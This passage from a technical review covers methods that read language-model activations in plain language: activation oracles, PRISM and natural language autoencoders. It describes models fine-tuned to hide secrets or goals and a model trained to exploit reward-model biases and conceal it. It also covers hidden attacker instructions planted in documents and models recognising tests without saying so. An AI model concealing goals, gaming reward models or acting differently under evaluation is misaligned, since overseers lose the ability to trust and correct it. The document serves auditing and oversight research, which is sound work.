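Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the meta-model had information that its target lacked. They fine-tuned the meta-model on the invented people before training it with LIT, then had it read an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. It gave the "correct" details 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful reader should score zero. That is a little strict, because a model that has learned the ten possible answers will sometimes guess right. But 45% for favourite foods is far above chance, so the meta-model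 was reporting details from its own fine-tuning as if they came from the target.

Answers can also come from the wording of the question. In one test, the target model had processed a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When the question stated that the official currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was. When the question more tentatively suggested the forint, LIT corrected it. Even harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

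### Reading a model from another family

Using two unrelated models would be a simpler way to keep their knowledge separate. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with the same data and settings, but it rarely answered correctly. Its accuracy on the currency question was 0.00, compared with 0.79 when Llama read its own activations. On the other five relations, its accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.20.

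Ministral was right 85% of the time when it saw the text, so lack of knowledge can't explain the zero. It must have failed to recover which country the text was about. Its answers were still fluent. For a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. It did better on questions like those in its training. When the target was told to speak like an artist, Ministral described the style roughly correctly. It had apparently learned to pick up the general character of a prompt but not the specific names in it.

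Li and colleagues say that inadequate training may be to blame and that they don't consider the task impossible. Later work supports their caution. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a shared meta-model based on Qwen3-4B to read activations from several model families. Its descriptions of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B remained competitive with those the two models gave of their own activations. But the scores measure overlap with reference texts, so they don't show whether the knowledge in the descriptions comes from the meta-model or from the model it reads.

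Models still seem to have some advantage in reading themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internals did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, and that explanations improved with the similarity between the two models. The most accurate meta-model is therefore likely to be a copy of the target. But a copy also has the same knowledge as the target, which makes it hardest to tell whether an answer came from the activations or from the copy's own knowledge.

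### Answers that the text can't supply

The final paper by Pan and colleagues neither cites nor answers the critique, though Li and colleagues thank Alexander Pan for helpful conversations. Pan and colleagues' best remaining evidence is probably the steering, which Li and colleagues didn't examine. The fact questions no longer support the claim that LIT reads the target's own knowledge. The PersonaQA results go further, showing the meta-model substituting its own knowledge for the target's, but they cover only models with about 8 billion weights and a limited set of tasks.

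Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that activations can yield more than the text. They suggest collecting questions that the target and the meta-model answer differently when given the same input, and checking whether the activations change the meta-model's answer. If the meta-model answers "England" when given the text "My name is Alice", but "Norway" when given the activations of a target that learned "Norway", the country must have come from the target.

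Even this would not fully meet their definition of privileged information, since someone could ask the target where Alice comes from. The invented biographies had the same weakness. The test would be more convincing with a fact that the target has learned but won't reveal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that, under its definitions, a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on information that is in the activations but not in the input. Secrets fine-tuned into a model are one example.

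Some evidence suggests that such secrets are readable. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a related type of meta-model to three copies of the same base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three processed the same text, and the meta-model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion can't explain this, because it would have given the same answer for all three. Karvonen and colleagues, who built activation oracles by training LatentQA models on more varied tasks, also report recovering information that a model learned in fine-tuning and that appears nowhere in the input.

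## Activation oracles: one model trained to answer many kinds of question (2025 to 2026)

LatentQA's meta-model learned only from questions about a target model's prompt, and on questions about facts it did no better than a copy of the model that saw only the text. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same sort of model, which they call an activation oracle, on a much broader mixture of data and tested it on questions unlike those in its training. Their most important tests use secrets that fine-tuning has put into the target model's weights, so text inversion can't reveal them.

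### A million training examples

The training data combine three kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Number | What the oracle has to do | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | LatentQA's dataset |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for instance to "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven existing datasets |
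| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or just after the activations | The text itself |

For context prediction, the researchers take one vector, or several neighbouring ones, from a web page or a chat, and the oracle has to write nearby words. Given the vector at "terrible" in "It was terrible!", for example, it might have to write "It was". These words never overlap with the tokens whose vectors it gets, so it can't just name those tokens. This is the easiest kind of data to produce in bulk because it needs no labelling and can come from any text. But text inversion also relies on recovering nearby words, a point critics later stressed.

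Two thirds of the classification examples contain only one vector, taken from near the end of the text. With all the vectors, the oracle could solve many of these tasks by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text from the vectors. The researchers also varied the token position, because an oracle that always read the same one generalised poorly.

The oracle is a copy of the target model, usually with a LoRA adapter. It reads activation vectors from a layer 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the target, and the layer is specified in its prompt. Karvonen and colleagues built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Training the Qwen oracle took 10 hours on one H100 GPU, and training the Llama oracle took 90 H200 GPU-hours. The team then used each oracle, without further training, on fine-tuned versions of its target.

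### Adding the vector at a matching length

LatentQA replaces the vector at each placeholder. When Karvonen and colleagues did this after the oracle's second layer, the length of the activations grew 100,000-fold during training. They therefore add the target's vector $v$ to the vector $h$ that the oracle already has at the placeholder, after rescaling $v$ to the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

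Suppose $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. Their lengths are 5 and 2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding $h$ gives (3, 9).

A vector of (0, 200) would also have given (3, 9). *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the added vector takes only its direction from the target and gets its length from the oracle's own state. This discards any information in the length of the target's vector. But it also lets the same oracle read an ordinary activation, an SAE feature or the difference between two activations without anyone having to find a suitable scale for each.

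### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues used three tests from earlier work on models that keep secrets. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma each learned to give hints about one word, such as "gold" or "moon", without writing it. The target was prompted to reveal its word and gave a reply that didn't reveal it. The oracle received the activations from this prompt and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

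In the user-gender test, Gemma models tailor their advice to a male or a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. In the side-constraint test, a Llama model receives a second instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. The model decodes the instruction and follows it without revealing it. This secret is in the prompt in encoded form, while the secrets in the other two tests are only in the weights. The oracle recovered 59% of the side constraints, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.

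These comparisons leave out methods that only prompt the target model. The best of these methods has the target continue a user message that begins with "The secret is". Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the work that prompting beat the oracle on the side-constraints test. On the other two tests, the oracle matched or beat every other method.

For each test, the researchers wrote two questions by hand and reported the score of the better one. They chose it on separate validation prompts, which limits how much the choice inflates the score, but an auditor who doesn't know a model's secrets can't choose a question this way. The score also depends on which tokens the oracle reads. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's data found 4.4% of the Taboo words when it read the whole prompt and 21.6% when it read only the token that opens the assistant's turn. The higher figure is about what an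 oracle trained on the full data mixture achieved when it read the whole prompt.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the way researchers train a behaviour into a target model also strongly affects how easily an oracle or any other tool can find it. A success rate on Taboo therefore partly reflects how researchers trained the Taboo models.

Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the test that LatentQA's meta-model had failed, which uses invented people whose details don't fit their names. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. Many of the answers are correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so repeating one popular answer would rarely score this well. The oracle apparently gets some of the target's knowledge from the activations but misses most of it. Claude Haiku's oracle reached 35%, but the additional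 kinds of training data made no clear difference there.

The target models' own knowledge was brittle. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models they were reading.

### The misalignment audit

The fourth test is about what fine-tuning changed in a model. Six models learned to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and half of their training data was ordinary chats. The fine-tuned model and the original both process a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The researchers then subtract the original's activations on the first ten tokens from the fine-tuned model's. This should remove most of what the two models have in common, including the joke, and leave the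 effect of the fine-tuning.

The oracle receives these differences and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Its training included no differences between activations. GPT-5 reads ten of the oracle's answers, can also query both models, and writes a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. Another model grades this hypothesis from 1 to 5.

The average grade was about 2, the same as for an earlier method that needed tuning on roughly 100 outputs per task. A grade of 2 means the hypothesis identifies the subject, such as financial advice, but not that the advice is bad. Karvonen and colleagues think higher grades may have been impossible because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject. But the models had still learned to give harmful advice on their subjects, and an auditor who noticed this would have received a higher grade.

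### What the additional training contributed

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of training data one at a time and tested twelve combinations of model and task. Ten scored highest with the full mixture, and in the other two the full mixture was within the margin of error of the best score. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they trained two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. Replacing 60% of the question-and-answer data with context prediction improved most scores, so variety helps even when the amount of data stays the same. Training on the full million examples helped further.

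The benefit of more varied training data was uneven. On all three secret-keeping tests, the oracle trained only on LatentQA's data was already about as good as the best earlier interpretability methods. The researchers also tried training on about 45,000 explanations of SAE features, which they generated for roughly $1,000, but left them out of the final training data because the results were mixed.

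They also acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong and never learned to express uncertainty. Anthropic adds that an oracle may be capable enough to draw conclusions that the target model has not drawn. For example, if the target's activations encode several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, an oracle could infer "Irish" from those details and report it as the target's belief. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can do little computation of its own.

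### Where the oracles failed

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), other researchers tested the public Qwen3 oracles on new tasks. They asked the oracles what the target was thinking about or unsure of while it reasoned through mathematics, physics and logic problems. A language model judged about half of 77 answers to be vague or generic, which makes them hard to prove wrong. The specific answers were often made up. For example, while the target was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters of the word BANANA.

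The researchers then designed three tasks that the oracle could not solve by recovering nearby text.

In the first, the target gets an arithmetic problem and the oracle has to predict the answer before the target writes any of it. The oracle repeatedly answered 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. This failure is bad for users because the answers look like real readings. We can conclude less about the activations from it, because the target may not have worked out the answer by then.

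The second task tests for sycophancy. The target chooses between two answers to a moral dilemma, and it switches its answer when the user hints at a preference. In its written reasoning, it defends the new answer without mentioning the user. Given the whole response, the oracle separated these responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which inflates its score. There were only ten prompts of each kind, so a score of 0.60 could come from guessing or from a fairly good detector.

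For the third task, the researchers removed a necessary detail from a puzzle, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 short passages, such as "That means we only need to", that the target wrote both when the puzzle was complete and when it wasn't. The oracle got activations from the same words in both cases, so the activations could differ only because of the target's earlier context. It gave the same verdict in both cases for 53 of the 54 passages, and it never named the missing detail. Again, the failure may be partly due to the activations, since the target had not noticed that anything was missing.

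The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers on some 2,300 such moments were correct and specific. The researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, and about 5% remained.

Those remaining successes might still have come from nearby words. To check, the researchers changed the mistake in the target's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the point where they took the activations. In one case, the target originally used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 is 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle correctly switched its explanation to the last digit, but "units digit" appeared right before the words whose activations it read. In 15 edited examples, every correct switch repeated a nearby keyword like this one.

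### Where they showed signal, and the run without activations

The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When predicting the words before an activation, the oracle scored 45% on a measure of word overlap, compared with 19.5% for a language model that saw only the text at that position. Given four possible explanations for a change of mind, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the text. That test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

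In a steering experiment, the researchers added a vector for pirate speech to the target model's activations, weakly enough that the model's output hardly changed. A language model reading the output detected nothing unusual, but the oracle detected that something was wrong. The oracle clearly got information from the activations that the visible text didn't give.

The study's most useful check is to run the oracle without any activations. Qwen3 contains information about politically sensitive events in China, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, but its replies often omit it. When Qwen3 gave a censored reply, the oracle could report the omitted information. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the conversation did about as well, and sometimes gave more detail.

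The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, and the answers it gave without them must have come from its own weights. Training on many questions about hidden information had apparently weakened the copy's censorship, so it answered questions on topics that the original model avoids. An auditor who saw only the normal run, with activations, could easily have thought these facts came from the target's activations. The researchers recommend testing future oracles without activations as standard practice.

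### Better data and a broader benchmark

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues published an attempt to fix these problems. Bauer's co-authors included Neel Nanda, who had co-written the original critique, and Karvonen. They blame much of the vagueness and hallucination on LatentQA's data. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details. The oracle has to answer anyway, so it learns to guess.

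For their replacement, the target model writes out its reasoning on a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the target is about to notice an error in its algebra, the question might be what it will do next. They also drew the context-prediction data from the target's own writing instead of web pages, read five neighbouring layers, and doubled the injection strength.

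AObench, a new set of eleven tests, measured the effect. In one test, the oracle reads the same words from different contexts and should give different answers. In others, it has to name a Taboo word or a number in a calculation, or say whether the target model is about to revise its reasoning. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the original recipe scored 0.244. Using the new questions raised the score to 0.310, and making all the changes together raised it to 0.435.

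The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new questions at first increased hallucinations, probably because the oracle made more claims specific enough to be wrong. The hallucination score, which averages four of the tests and rises as errors fall, then improved from 68.8% to 84.6%. The evidence on layers is also less settled than the benchmark suggests, because Bauer and colleagues report in their ICML abstract that reading several layers brought no substantial improvement.

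Bauer and colleagues also dispute part of the critique. Qwen's oracles tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy can be close to chance even if "yes" becomes more likely in the right cases. On Bauer and colleagues' own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the earlier failure, because the critics' 0.60 was already an AUROC. The critics' small number of prompts or their use of a larger Qwen model might account for the rest.

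It is now a sensible precaution to compare the probabilities an oracle assigns to possible answers instead of reading the answer it gives. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a target model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and compare the probability the oracle assigns to each word.

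The oracle also scores higher when given more activations. When asked why an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the activation from one token and 2.10 with activations from fifty. Qwen, given the full text and the same question, scored about as well as the oracle did with twenty tokens' activations.

Another remedy is to ask repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of cases remained, so the method also discards many correct answers.

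The most important comparison is in a footnote. Early in the project, the researchers trained a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this single run strong evidence. If the result held across all the tests, they write, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains but would be no better than a text reader for monitoring a model.

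### The case for scaling up

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the method should keep improving as its training data grows in size and variety. Their experiments support this up to a million examples, which is a small dataset for training a language model. Since an oracle can take any question, one large training run could serve many uses.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a much larger version of the idea. A model would first learn from a large, varied collection of experiments on a target model, then train on oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language. An auditor could ask it when the target deliberately underperforms, or whether the target's written reasoning determines its answer.

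It is hard to find training data that can scale and also teach the right skill. Bauer and colleagues found that context prediction improves very predictably with more training, but they warn that the oracle may just be learning surface statistics of text. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Reinforcement learning gave unstable results, mainly because the language model judging the answers couldn't reliably distinguish good ones from bad ones.

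A newer comparison also gives the oracle a modest place. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests ways of detecting sycophancy, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle came from a Transluce project on scaling oracles to models with a trillion parameters. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
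| Observer trained inside the target | 0.907 |
| Target fine-tuned to be honest, then asked | 0.864 |
| More capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Target asked directly | 0.776 |

The observer is a role added to the target model, alongside the user and the assistant. It is trained to answer questions about the assistant, using answers that the researchers check against the assistant's behavior. Because it uses the same weights and reads the same conversation, it can draw on everything the assistant computed, while an oracle gets only selected vectors. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so access to the target's computation seems to help a good deal.

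The comparison covers one target model, and the cheating test has only 40 examples. The researchers also can't tell whether the observer reports internal states or has just learned to predict the assistant's behaviour. Still, the oracle did slightly worse than a model that read only the transcript, even though most of these tests involve something the target has a reason to hide.

### Predictive Concept Decoders: answers through a short list of concepts

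An oracle's answer doesn't show which parts of the activation it depends on. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, published in the same month as the original oracles, uses two models. An encoder turns the activations into a short list of concepts from a large learned set. A decoder then answers the question from this list, without access to the activations. For "It was terrible!", the encoder might list only "harsh judgement" and "film review". If the user asks whether the speaker would recommend the film, the decoder has to infer the answer from those two concepts.

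The list resembles an SAE's active features, but the encoder learns concepts that help the decoder predict what the target model will do, rather than concepts that rebuild the activation. The encoder and decoder first train on large amounts of unlabelled text and then learn to answer questions. With more data, the concepts became easier to explain and the answers improved. The system could detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), secret hints and concepts planted in the target, and infer attributes of the user.

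A user can check the decoder's answer against the short list of concepts. If the decoder reports that the target is hiding a secret and no concept on the list relates to secrecy, the decoder probably guessed. The short list should also make text inversion harder, because a few concepts can't encode a whole sentence word for word. But the decoder is still a language model with its own knowledge, so given the concept "Norway" it could add facts that the target never used. The check also depends on the explanations of the concepts, which can be wrong in the same ways as explanations of neurons and SAE features.

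### PRISM: a list of the target's instructions

Oracles answer one question at a time, so an auditor has to think of the right one. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a meta-model that takes no question and lists all the instructions it finds. It is meant for models acting as agents, whose instructions may come from a user, a company's system prompt or a web page planted by an attacker.

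PRISM reads the activations from the last 128 tokens of the target's response and writes a list. It first learns to imitate correct lists for about 280,000 prompts. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a language model as judge. The reward for a list is

$$r = C - 0.4\,H - P$$

where $C$ is the share of the true instructions that the list covers, $H$ the share of its items that have no support, and $P$ a penalty for lists that are much too long or too short. Suppose a user asks for an email to a boss that is polite, gives the date of a meeting and doesn't mention a surprise party. That makes four instructions. A list with three of them and one invented item has a coverage of 3/4 and a hallucination rate of 1/4, so it earns 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. Missed instructions cost more than invented ones because a human reader can spot an invented item but not a missing one.

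The main test measured how often each system found the instruction that mattered for security. In half of the cases, the prompt gave the target a secret goal to conceal. In the other half, an attacker's instruction was buried in a document, email or web page:

| System | Concealed goals found | Attackers' instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only the response | 56% | 54% |
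| Activation oracle | 44% | 46% |
| LatentQA | 37% | 34% |

The oracle and LatentQA models here read activations from Qwen3.5-9B, as PRISM does. They tended to summarise the main task in one line and leave out the rest. The test required lists, which favours a model trained to write them. But GPT-5.5, which had no such training and no access to the activations, still found more of the dangerous instructions than the oracle did.

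However, GPT-5.5 didn't get the prompt, whereas the target's activations were computed with it. Gressel and colleagues tested how much this mattered by keeping the response fixed and blocking the target's attention to the prompt while they collected the activations. PRISM's average coverage over all instructions fell from 77% to 54%, so a good part of its information had come from the prompt through attention. Someone who has the prompt could therefore ask an ordinary language model to list the instructions, which is how the researchers made the correct lists.

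Knowing which instructions the target is following would be more valuable, but PRISM's training labels don't record that. On a benchmark of deceptive tasks, the target complied with only 9 of 300 prompts, but PRISM still listed 87% of the harmful instructions. A user couldn't tell from the list whether the target had obeyed an instruction or refused it. As a next step, Gressel and colleagues propose labelling each instruction as followed or not followed.

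## Natural language autoencoders: checking a description by rebuilding the activation (2026)

PRISM and the activation oracles learned from correct answers that researchers supplied. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that doesn't need such answers. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

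OpenAI had tested its neuron explanations similarly, by having GPT-4 simulate a neuron from its explanation. An NLA rebuilds a whole residual-stream vector and is trained directly on its reconstruction score. But a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be false, and much of the criticism since May has been about this.

### The round trip

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, in which the activation, multiplied by a large constant, replaces one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to and including the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and bias turn its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

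Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to a length of 1 and measure the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If the original is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The loss is the average of this number over many activations. Whether a given loss is good depends on how much activations differ from each other, so the team reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

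$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. If the loss is 0.15 and the activations have a variance of 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

### From summaries to reinforcement learning

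A fresh copy of the target model responds with nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, because it was never trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a history text that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", one of Claude's answers is that the next token must complete the name of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

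Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses based on the text. The team acknowledges that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and their characteristic layout persists through all the later training.

The next stage doesn't use Claude's summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. These are invented errors for the activation at the exclamation mark in "It was terrible!":

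| Description | Error | Compared with the average error of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| A harsh verdict on a film, with reasons likely to follow | 0.20 | 0.20 better |
| A film review | 0.35 | 0.05 better |
| A bread recipe | 0.65 | 0.25 worse |

Reinforcement learning makes the first two descriptions more likely and the third less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to map each description closer to the original vector.

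Nothing in this reward favors readable English, and the two models could settle on a code of meaningless tokens. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Besides the warm start, the team uses a penalty on the verbalizer's reward:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{current verbalizer} \,\|\, \text{warm-started verbalizer})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set β to 0.01 for an NLA that reads Qwen3-8B's activations. At this setting, a change in wording that adds 1 to the divergence improves the training objective only if it raises the reward by more than 0.01.

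Each doubling of the training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, and the finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method called "cycle-consistent activation oracles", with the same kind of warm start, reward and penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it while writing their paper. They also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed a similar design in 2023.

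### Why Claude answered English questions in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

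They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Well before the reply began, the descriptions often mentioned the language the model later used, but hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This is good confirmation because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate. Showing that these examples caused the behaviour would require training a model without them.

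### Editing a planned rhyme

The second case tests whether a description captures something that affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to complete the couplet. Its usual second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit.

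The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors. They scaled this difference to $\alpha$ times the length of the model's activation at the line break and added it to that activation.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

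The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt told Opus that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have changed something other than the probability of a particular word. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

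### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations before release, and the results mean less if a model recognises the simulation. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

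Because nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways that should make suspicion of a test more or less likely, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each conversation, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies. They counted the conversation as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions.

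The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. The model counted as aware of being tested in two of 50 internal coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed awareness in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude.ai.

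In the second comparison, the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. In the third, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

This is fairly good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion. The percentages mean little, though, because a conversation counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions refers to testing. If the descriptions were independent, references to testing in 0.6% of them would make 26% of conversations count as aware. The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, and even the descriptions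 of tokens right next to an openly expressed suspicion did not mention it.

The suspicion could also come from the verbalizer, which is a copy of Opus and may recognise a benchmark's format itself. Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is less likely to add such inferences because it gets one activation instead of the whole conversation.

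### The hidden-objective audit

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help uncover a model's hidden motive. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research at Anthropic, had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

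An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents had access to all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in either case.

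When agents could search only the early training documents, which included the invented ones, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a known behaviour to its motive.

In earlier research, an SAE helped with this audit only if its training data included the invented documents. The new SAE and NLA were both trained on general text, so the NLA has an advantage here. But the agents still failed in at least 85% of their attempts without training data. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. This change seems reasonable, but it makes winning easier for agents with such tools.

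The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for biases in reward models. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

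The verbalizer also started as a copy of the dishonest model, so it inherited what that model had learned from the invented documents. The phrase "known reward model biases" in a description could therefore come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. This matters less in an audit than it did for LatentQA's fact questions, because the verbalizer got the knowledge from the model under investigation. However, the ambiguity makes it harder to show that the model was using this knowledge at a particular token.

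### Turning the verbalizer into an oracle

An NLA can't take questions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers for Opus 4.6 on LatentQA's data. The resulting activation oracles did better than one trained on the same data with no earlier training in reading activations. More reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did best.

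A simpler preparation, much like the context prediction used for the original oracles, often worked about as well and required fewer resources. But in one test, after two or three million examples, models prepared this way ignored the questions and wrote out the preceding text instead.

Small changes in a question's wording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

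### False details and hidden codes

NLAs often make false claims about the text that the target model is reading. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. Reconstructions improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed about the same and the quality of the writing steadily declined.

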